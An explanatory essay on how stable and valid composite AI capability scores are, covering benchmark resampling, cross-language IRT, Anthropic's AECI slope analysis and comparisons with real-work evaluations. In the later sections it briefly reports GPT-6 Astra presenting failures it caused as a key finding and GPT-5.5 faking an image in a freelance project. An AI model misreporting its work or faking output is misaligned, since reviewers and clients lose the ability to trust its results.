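Testing the effect of size requires a separate experiment, in which researchers train small and large models on the same text. If the larger models scored better on every benchmark, that would confirm that size causes the improvement, but not that it acts through one ability. To investigate that, the researchers could run the chemistry experiment at each size and check whether the gains spread more widely in the larger models.

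Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tested part of the format explanation by giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. The firm could do something similar with open-weight models. If the correlation between its maths and coding scores fell sharply after equal training for both tests, differences in how developers had prepared their models probably explained much of the original correlation.

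## Checking whether the score stays stable

Even if the imaginary firm knew why its models' scores rise and fall together, its technical score could still depend on details nobody meant to measure. Another prompt, set of questions or way of running the models might put a different model first. The firm can check this by changing one of these at a time and recalculating the score.

### What to vary

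| What the firm changes | What a large effect would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it runs the test again) | Chance in the models' answers or in the grading |
| Prompt or answer format | Part of the score is skill at one format |
| Sample of questions | The test has too few questions, or draws them from too few sources |
| Choice of benchmarks | The total reflects what the makers decided to include |
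| Language | Translation changes what the questions measure, or some models are weaker in that language |
| Tools and effort settings | The score describes a model together with one set-up |
| Date | Questions have leaked, the service has changed, or a refit has moved old scores |

The set-up can affect a score more than the choice of model. One part of the set-up is the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. In one Anthropic test, models have to make a piece of code run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, made it 399 times faster with the standard scaffold.

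Hardware can change a ranking too. Another test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In June 2026, Anthropic discovered that past runs had used whichever type of processor was available, and repeated the test on a single type. The speedup for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 22.3 to 35.5 times, while the one for Opus 4.6 went only from 30.1 to 30.8, so the two models changed places. (The older figures also vary between Anthropic's own documents, which put Opus 4.6 at 34 in April and 30.1 in June.)

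Sometimes a new version of a test reverses a small gap between two models. Anthropic updated a virology test so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 to Claude Opus 5's 0.59 on the old version, and 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic considers these differences too small to be meaningful. If that's right, we can't tell from either version which model knows more virology.

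### Ranks, gaps and trends

A score can be stable enough to rank models but not to estimate a trend, because changing the benchmarks can alter the gaps between models without changing their order.

Zhu's price index had this problem, since its ranking barely changed when the trend did. A ranking can also look stable overall but change at the top, as it did in *AI Cartography*. The firm should therefore check each kind of claim separately. For ranks, it can count how many pairs of models change places, especially among the leaders. For gaps, it needs a range for the difference between two models, and for trends, it needs a range for the slope.

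### Resampling, with a small example

The firm can estimate how much a result depends on the choice of benchmarks by resampling them in the same way as passages, drawing a new set at random each time with repeats allowed.

Suppose the firm adds two more maths tests to its composite, bringing it to five benchmarks, and both come from the same competition archive as the first. Model A leads model B by 6 points on each maths test and trails by 3 points on each of the coding and science tests. With equal weights, A's average lead is 2.4 points.

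If the firm resamples the benchmarks individually, each new set has five draws, and A leads whenever at least two of them are maths, which happens 91% of the time. That figure may overstate the evidence for A, because the three maths tests share a source and may agree only for that reason. If A's developer trained it on problems from that archive, A would do well on all three.

The firm should instead resample sources. It draws three times, with replacement, from maths, coding and science, and includes all three maths tests each time it draws maths. A now leads only if the firm draws maths at least once, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

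Resampling can't show that a set of benchmarks is unrepresentative, because every resample is drawn from that same set. Suppose a composite has 40 benchmarks, 36 of them about coding. Model C leads model D by 5 points on every coding benchmark and trails by 5 points on the other four. Its average lead is 4 points, and resampling gives a 95% interval of about 3.1 to 4.9, since nearly every resample also consists mostly of coding benchmarks. But a company that divides its work equally between coding and other tasks would find the two models equally good. Adding more coding benchmarks would narrow the interval further without making it more relevant to that company.

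### How the mix of questions changes the results

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to the subjects it covers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compares the subject of each question in BenchHub, its collection of 54 benchmarks, with the subjects that the benchmark's makers advertised. Among the English questions, 65.1% fell outside the advertised subjects. For example, some ToolBench questions require knowing which NBA teams players used to be on.

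The program that labelled the questions has a measured error rate of about 13%, which could account for only a small part of the 65.1%. The advertised subjects are less certain, though two researchers who identified them separately agreed on 91.7% of the benchmarks. The 65.1% also doesn't mean that most questions are in the wrong benchmark. A test of tool use has to ask about some subject, and basketball may be as suitable as any other. The result matters when someone interprets a score as a measure of subject knowledge.

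Benchmarks with similar purposes can also differ widely in subject matter. More than half of the questions in MMLU and in MixEval, another general benchmark, are about the humanities and social sciences, compared with 25.5% in Chatbot Arena, which collects users' own questions. KMMLU, a Korean counterpart of MMLU, is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and maths. A model that scores lower on KMMLU than on MMLU could therefore be weaker in Korean or in those subjects.

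The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 of the English questions. Of the 105 pairs of models, 29.5% changed order between Science and Art & Sports. Chance alone will reverse some pairs with close scores, and many of these pairs must have been close, since six of the 15 models belong to the Qwen3 family. Counting the reversals between two random sets of questions, the same sizes as the two subjects, would show how many to expect from chance.

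They also built 100 tests of 1,000 questions with each of four sampling schemes. The first chose questions at random, and the second balanced the sample by subject. The third copied the subject proportions of MixEval, and the fourth copied those of Chatbot Arena.

| Result | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across schemes | 3.39 points | 4.95 points |
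| Largest such difference for any model | 4.95 points | 7.25 points |
| Comparisons of two schemes in which a model's ranks differed significantly | 53.3% | 54.4% |

An accuracy difference of 3 or 4 points is larger than many of the gaps that developers advertise. It may not change the ranking, because a mix with more hard subjects lowers every model's score. The last row shows that ranks did shift, but not by how much. The shift could be small, since with 100 tests per scheme, a statistical test can detect a shift of a fraction of a place. The researchers accept that the overall shape of a leaderboard can stay the same despite such changes.

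A buyer can use this sensitivity by choosing a mix of questions that resembles its own work. For an English legal chatbot, the researchers selected questions that combined law, reasoning and free-form answers. Compared with a general mix, Qwen3-30B rose from second place to first, and Qwen3-32B fell from third place to outside the top five.

### Whether results carry over between languages

Translating a benchmark tests a stronger kind of stability, because each translated question is supposed to be the same question. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, reported what happens to the properties of individual items. They tested just over 100 open-weight models on MGSM's maths problems in 11 languages and on 400 Global MMLU questions in 7. Their fullest IRT model has three parameters for each item:

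P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is discrimination, as before. The new parameter c is the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right, for instance by guessing. The researchers fitted this model and two simpler ones separately in each language, then compared how each pair of languages ranked the items:

| Property of the item | Average rank correlation, MGSM | Average rank correlation, Global MMLU |
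|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (simplest model) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

A question that is hard in English tends to be hard in other languages too, but one that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Telugu. Noisy estimates could produce the same pattern, so the researchers split the set of models in half and fitted each half separately within one language. The estimates from the two halves agreed well.

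This matters for composites because discrimination determines how much each item counts. Weights that suit English answers may be close to arbitrary in another language. ECI's slopes average over all the items in a benchmark, so they could be more stable than the weights of single items, but someone would have to test that.

Dhar and colleagues also looked for questions that became harder or easier in translation than the language's general difficulty would explain. They estimated this general difficulty from the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. On average, 48.3% of the remaining questions in MGSM and 31.8% in Global MMLU shifted significantly in difficulty relative to English. In Swahili, 69% of the Global MMLU questions did. The average shift across both benchmarks was equivalent to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct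 answer.

Model rankings were more robust. The researchers selected half of the questions using results in one language, then used that half to rank models in another language. On MGSM, this ranking correlated at about 0.95 with the ranking from the full test. On Global MMLU, the correlation was 0.88 when they selected questions by difficulty alone and 0.73 when they used all three parameters. These correlations are slightly inflated because the selected half is part of the full test. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models.

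### Anthropic's version of ECI

Stability matters more when people use a composite score to help decide whether a model is dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model.) AECI uses the same kind of S-curve as ECI, fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks link the two sets of results. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores, but they can't reproduce AECI.

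Anthropic calculates error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the results. These intervals are probably too narrow to show how much a new set of benchmarks would change the score. Any two of the subsets have about 80% of their benchmarks in common, so the results vary less than they would with fresh ones. For a simple average, when each subset contains a share *f* of the benchmarks,

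variation across subsets = √((1 − f) / f) × standard error

With *f* at 0.8, the variation is only half the standard error. That ratio is approximate because AECI isn't a simple average. Choosing benchmarks individually also ignores any families of related benchmarks, such as the three maths tests in the example.

Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is which benchmarks to include. It used the ones it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It also had too few hard benchmarks. Most were below Mythos Preview's level, and a near-perfect score shows that a model is above a certain level but not how far above. This may be why AECI intervals for the newest models tend to extend further upwards than downwards.

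### A slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3

Anthropic used AECI mainly to find out whether its models were improving faster than before. It took each model's best-scoring configuration and kept only the models that scored higher than every earlier one. It then fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means progress was twice as fast after the breakpoint.

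The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three recent models marked the breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slope was almost the same in both cases, so the difference in the ratio comes from the later slope.

When the break is at Opus 4.6, the ratio depends heavily on when Mythos Preview was released. The later slope covers the two months between Opus 4.6's release in February and Mythos Preview's in April. An 8-point gain in two months is a rate of 48 points a year. If Mythos Preview had come out two months later with the same score, the rate would have been 24.

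Anthropic also recalculated the ratio without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models. It describes the ratio as relatively stable in these checks, but concludes elsewhere in the card that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. These statements could both be true if the trend always bent upwards but by different amounts. Anthropic could have settled this by publishing the ratio from each check. It also refitted the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out, but it doesn't report the result.

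### What Anthropic concluded from the slope

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. AECI served as a first filter for the second condition, because if capabilities are not accelerating at all, AI is presumably not accelerating them. If capabilities are accelerating, the cause has to be investigated separately.

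In April the filter couldn't rule anything out, because the trend had bent upwards. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress:

- Staff who had worked on the identifiable advances said in interviews that they had made them without much help from AI.
- The slope reflects the work that produced Mythos Preview, so any speed-up would have come from earlier models.
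- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast.
- Several early claims that the model had made major research contributions turned out to be exaggerated.

The second reason also weakens the filter. If AECI reflects only the effects of earlier models, a steady trend can't rule out that the newest model will speed up research.

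Anthropic gave the most weight to evidence from outside the composite. Its staff had used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work, and the company judged that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to its scaffold. Anthropic describes the interviews as its most direct evidence about the cause of the bend, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly. It was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

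Giving AECI a minor role seems right because the slope ratio varied so much. But outsiders can check little of the argument, because the index uses private benchmarks and the rest relies on the judgement of the company's own staff.

### What later system cards reported

When only the newest model departs from the trend, a jump and a change of slope look the same on the graph, and only later models' scores can distinguish them. Claude Opus 4.7 came out shortly after Mythos Preview and was on the old trend line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Mythos Preview's higher position to its greater size. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 didn't advance on Mythos Preview either.

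The June card for Claude Mythos 5 provided a better test. In the same fit of the index, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 158.9 and Mythos 5 161.3, a gain of 2.4 points in two months. The old slope of about 15.7 points a year predicts a gain of 2.7, while the two later slopes from April predict 5.0 and 11.6. The result fits the old slope best and is strong evidence against the steepest one. It is only weak evidence against the slope that predicts 5.0, because each score has error bars of about 4 points.

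In July, Anthropic reported a score of 162.1 for Claude Opus 5, the highest so far but statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation because it judged that the model hadn't advanced the frontier. The choice probably makes little difference because the gap is so small, but a fixed rule for including models would avoid the need to decide each time.

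By September, when Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the older models' scores had changed:

| Model | June | July | September (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 161.3 | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) |
| Opus 5 | | 162.1 | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) |
| Mythos 5.1 | | | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) |

Mythos 5 lost 1.8 points and Opus 5 lost 1.4 because Anthropic had updated its data and refitted the index. Both shifts are larger than Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5 in September. Someone who compared Mythos 5.1's September score with Opus 5's July score would have put Opus 5 very slightly ahead. Anthropic points out that the shifts are well within the error bars, but so are the differences between these models. Scores from different cards should therefore not go on the same graph.

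Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos Preview's jump was probably a one-time event that raised the whole trend line without making it steeper. The June, July and September cards report AECI scores and compare them with the trend, but their text doesn't give an updated slope ratio. In all three, the company still gave the most weight to its experience of using the model.

### What to publish with a composite

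Anyone who publishes a composite should report how the result changes across defensible choices, what happens without each family of benchmarks, and the scores for each field. Here is how the firm could do this for models A and B:

| Version of the score | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Five benchmarks, equal weights | 2.4 |
| Three fields, equal weights | 0 |
| Without the maths family | −3.0 |
| Without coding | 3.8 |
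| Without science | 3.8 |
| Maths only | 6.0 |
| Coding only | −3.0 |
| Science only | −3.0 |

A's overall lead comes entirely from counting maths three times. Removing only one maths test would have hidden this, because A would still have led by 1.5 points, so the firm has to remove the whole family of maths tests.

A choice is defensible if someone could justify it to the intended users without knowing which model it favours. The firm should list these choices, including the weights, prompts, effort settings and languages, before it sees the results, and then publish the full range of leads they produce. It could also report how many versions of the score A wins on. That count isn't the probability that A is better, because the versions overlap and the firm picked them.

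Claims about trends need the same checks. A developer that reports a slope ratio should report it for every reasonable breakpoint, and again leaving out one family of benchmarks at a time. Whenever it refits the index or replaces a test, it should publish the old and new scores for the same models, so that readers can tell changes in the models from changes in the scale.

If A leads in some versions and B in others, the firm should call them tied and direct buyers to the scores for each field. An engineering company would probably choose B.

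## Checking the score against work outside the benchmarks

The imaginary firm's scores by field favour model B for an engineering company, but nobody has checked whether any of the firm's scores predict performance on engineering work. A score has criterion validity if it agrees with an independent outcome, such as the share of a model's code changes that engineers accept. It has predictive validity if it forecasts later outcomes. If a composite is meant to measure an ability, it should predict results that weren't used to build it. Kearns partly tested this by predicting left-out tasks, but those tasks came from the same benchmark as the others.

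### What a fair test needs

The firm should start with types of task that its benchmarks don't contain, such as tracing a fault in a factory's control software or writing a design proposal for a client. Testing models on questions held back from its coding benchmark would only show that a model that does well on part of the benchmark also does well on the rest.

A team checking a composite score against outside work should also write down its predictions before anyone sees the results. For each model, it could state what share of the work reviewers will accept and how large a prediction error would count as a failure. Otherwise, it could try acceptance rates, completion times and customer ratings until one of them correlated with the score. Reviewers shouldn't know which model did the work, since they may expect more from a famous one.

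The predictions then have to beat simpler ones. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, so a release date or a parameter count may predict engineering work quite well. Suppose the technical score correlates at 0.90 with accepted work and at 0.90 with release date, and release date correlates at 0.85 with accepted work. The partial correlation between the score and the work, with release date held fixed, is

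(0.90 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √[(1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)] = 0.59

The score still adds something, though much less than 0.90 suggests. The firm should make the same comparison with the coding score alone. If the coding score predicts engineering work equally well, the maths and science tests aren't improving the prediction.

Finally, the test needs enough models that differ enough in ability for a relationship to show up. A study needs about 85 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. There aren't that many at the frontier, so a study of frontier models has to get its precision from using many tasks.

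### Why a good predictor can fail among the leaders

Here are seven invented models from several years, with their composite scores and the share of their work that reviewers accepted:

| Model | Composite score | Work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| P | 110 | 12% |
| Q | 125 | 25% |
| R | 140 | 43% |
| S | 160 | 66% |
| T | 161 | 58% |
| U | 162 | 64% |
| V | 163 | 60% |

Across all seven models, the correlation is 0.99. Among the last four, S, T, U and V, it is −0.42, and the model with the lowest score does the best work. The composite easily distinguishes P from V, but the last four have such close scores that other differences between them determine which does better work.

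Statisticians call this restriction of range. Universities have the same problem when they check whether an admission test predicts grades, because they have grades only for the students they admitted, most of whom scored well.

We can work out how much to expect. Suppose work quality equals the composite score plus other influences that are unrelated to it and have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' composite scores have a standard deviation of *s*, then

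correlation = s / √(s² + 3²)

The correlation is 0.96 when *s* is 10, as it might be for models released over several years, and 0.32 when *s* is 1. A model with a 10-point lead on the composite would do better work than its rival 99% of the time, while a model with a 1-point lead would do so 59% of the time. A composite can therefore be a good guide for deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model, but nearly useless for choosing between the current top two.

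### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested leading models on tasks its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The score was the share of requirements that a model's work met, and the requirements were those Epoch AI would apply to an employee.

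*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. That still counts as failure, because someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. The missing 35% may also include the hardest requirements. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which would have misled a reader who trusted the rest of the analysis.

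The November round included two newer models that were nearly tied at the top of ECI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded their work by hand and gave Claude Fable 5.2 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

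This is a clear example of two models with similar composite scores and very different results at work. If the two rounds are comparable, they also show a higher composite score without better results at work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, although it was 5 points higher on the Intelligence Index.

How far this generalises is much less certain. We can't tell from six models how well ECI predicts performance on work outside the benchmarks, because even an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.9. The 17-point gap between the two leaders is uncertain too. If there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% interval for the gap would run from roughly 0 to 34 points.

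The tasks also come from one small research organisation, and they change as models improve. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Dropping tasks that models can already do is reasonable for a test of what remains to be automated, but it makes the average understate how much of the whole job they can handle.

The same two models rank in the opposite order on another collection of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4%. If each task were scored as pass or fail, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Safety filters also blocked some of the work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment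 research, which lowered both models' scores for reasons that have little to do with ability.

The two results needn't conflict, because Epoch AI's research and design tasks differ a lot from chip design and trading. A single composite can't predict two opposite rankings, so a buyer would have to judge which set of tasks is more like its own work.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. It gives AI agents 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. People compare each result with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good.

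The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates for seven models that also have ECI scores in Epoch AI's September data:

| Model | Release | ECI | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 4.2% |
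| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15.8% |

Across seven models, the automation rate on paid work has a rank correlation of 0.93 with ECI and 0.96 with release date. The difference between those two figures is not meaningful with so few models, and the three newest models had better software for using tools and checking their work. Still, these data provide no evidence that ECI predicts the ranking better than release date does.

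ECI and the automation rate rank GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differently, but this is weak evidence against ECI. The models are one ECI point apart, with overlapping intervals, and the gap between automation rates of 8.3% and 6.3% is five projects.

The gaps in November were much larger. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports an automation rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place on ECI in October, so their similar automation rates were consistent with their composite scores. Fable 5.2's ECI is probably not far above theirs, since each new record in the first half of 2026 beat the last by only about 1 to 3 points.

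A small lead on ECI could correspond to a large one on freelance projects. The log-odds of success on these projects rose by about 0.15 per ECI point between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and by about 0.19 between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. At those rates, raising the success rate from 21% to 41.3% would take 5 or 6 ECI points. If Fable 5.2's lead is smaller than that, it has strengths on these projects that the composite doesn't measure. But two pairs of models are too few to estimate the conversion reliably, and the set-up may also have differed.

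The results also depend on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on four older systems. On newer models it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with the 6.25% that people had passed. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and catching this required opening the 3D model. The judge still ranked the models much as people did (a correlation of 0.90). An analyst who used its verdicts as the outcome would therefore find that ECI predicted the order of the models, but would greatly overestimate how much work they could do.

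### Code that a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether an AI-written change is good enough for a project's maintainer to merge. This standard is closer to what an engineering company needs than a set of automatic tests, which badly written code can also pass. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

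These scores depend on how long each model works on a problem. Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at medium. Raising Fable 5.2 to its maximum setting increased the average cost to $44.70 per task and lowered its score. At the lower "high" setting, Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 per task for nearly the same score, although its price per word is half of Fable's. A prediction about coding work should therefore state the effort setting and the budget as well as the model.

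FrontierCode makes up 15% of version 5 of the Intelligence Index, so it can't serve as independent support for the index. Fable 5.2's 6.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode would by itself add almost a point to its lead on the index. To test whether the index predicts mergeable code, an analyst first has to recalculate it without FrontierCode. If the question is whether a general ability carries over to programming, it makes sense to leave out Terminal-Bench 4.0 too.

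FrontierCode and the Remote Labor Index are themselves benchmarks, with fixed tasks, scoring rules and published results. Either can serve as an outside criterion for a composite that doesn't include it, but neither directly measures the outcome a buyer ultimately cares about. FrontierCode uses a maintainer's likely verdict to approximate whether a change gets merged and still works a year later, while the Remote Labor Index approximates whether a client would pay by comparing the output with a freelancer's work. Once a test becomes well known, developers also have a reason to train for it, as they did with older coding benchmarks, which may weaken its link to real work.

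Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems, but if engineers give the hardest jobs to the model they trust most, that model will have more failures. The firm could avoid this by persuading an engineering company to assign each incoming job to A or B at random and hide the model's name from reviewers. If reviewers would accept 40% of one model's work and 50% of the other's, the company would need about 390 jobs per model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large company might complete that many in a few weeks.

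### Predicting METR's time horizons

Another common check on ECI is METR's time horizon, which measures task length. The two measures have followed very similar paths over several years. By the conversion formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 0.84-unit gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet means GPT-5's horizon should be exp(3.69 × 0.84), or about 22, times as long.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures have risen steeply. Suppose two unrelated measures each rise by 10 points a year for six years, and each model's results vary randomly and independently around the two trends, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Across models released evenly over the six years, the measures would still correlate at 0.97. Among models released within the same six months, the correlation would be 0.19, all of it due to growth during those months.

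A better test would check whether models with an unusually high ECI for their release date also have unusually long time horizons. Researchers could fit the formula to models released before a certain date, forecast the horizons of later ones, and compare the errors with those of a forecast based on release dates alone. The published formula describes horizons that METR had already measured, so its fit doesn't show how accurate such forecasts would be.

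Even if ECI predicted METR's time horizons perfectly, it might still be a poor guide to whether a model can do other work, such as freelance jobs. METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that this didn't hold for its freelance projects, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person would need increased. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

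### Predicting success from the demands of a task

A composite gives one number per model, which doesn't show how the model will do on individual tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that even a single benchmark's average has this weakness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a maths competition, but that average gives the same estimated chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

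Their alternative, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates what each task requires on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes these demands as what a fully competent solver would have to meet to answer correctly. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how much material it contains. A language model rates the tasks using written rubrics, and people checked a sample of its ratings.

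Zhou and colleagues used 18 scales to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and tested 15 language models on the questions. They plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale, and summarised each curve as an ability level. The resulting profile of 18 abilities doesn't depend on which other models were tested, unlike an ability estimate from IRT or factor analysis.

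A simplified version with four abilities shows what a profile adds:

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Model F | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Task's demands | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

Models E and F have the same average, but only F has enough of the first ability for the task. If E fails, its ability profile also suggests why.

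The researchers trained a separate program for each model to predict its chance of answering a question correctly. The program used the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text directly, one based on embeddings and the other a fine-tuned language model. The ratings gave better predictions, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of the program's training data. This may be because a predictor trained on wording can learn patterns specific to the old benchmarks, while a demand for logical reasoning can occur in any benchmark.

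The result supports using several abilities to predict success, but it doesn't directly test that approach against a composite score. A direct test would need a predictor with one ability per model and one difficulty rating per question. Some of ADeLe's accuracy comes from question features that have little to do with ability. For example, multiple-choice questions are easier to guess, and a question that combines ten simple sums gives a model ten chances to make a mistake.

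The results also depend on the ratings. If the language model that rates the questions tends to give high ratings to those it has trouble with, and the tested models have trouble with the same questions, the predictions will be accurate even though the scales don't measure what their names suggest. Checking the ratings against people's guards against this only to the extent that people can judge what a question demands of a machine. Researchers could also repeat the procedure with a different rater, or with rubrics that divide up the abilities differently, to see whether the profiles stay similar and the predictions stay accurate.

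The tested models are also well behind the current leaders. A model that exceeds nearly all the demands in the battery will score high on every scale, so its profile won't distinguish it from competing models. The engineering company could avoid this problem by rating a few hundred of its own jobs, including some that the best models fail. It could then check whether profiles built from half the jobs predict success on the other half better than its technical score does.
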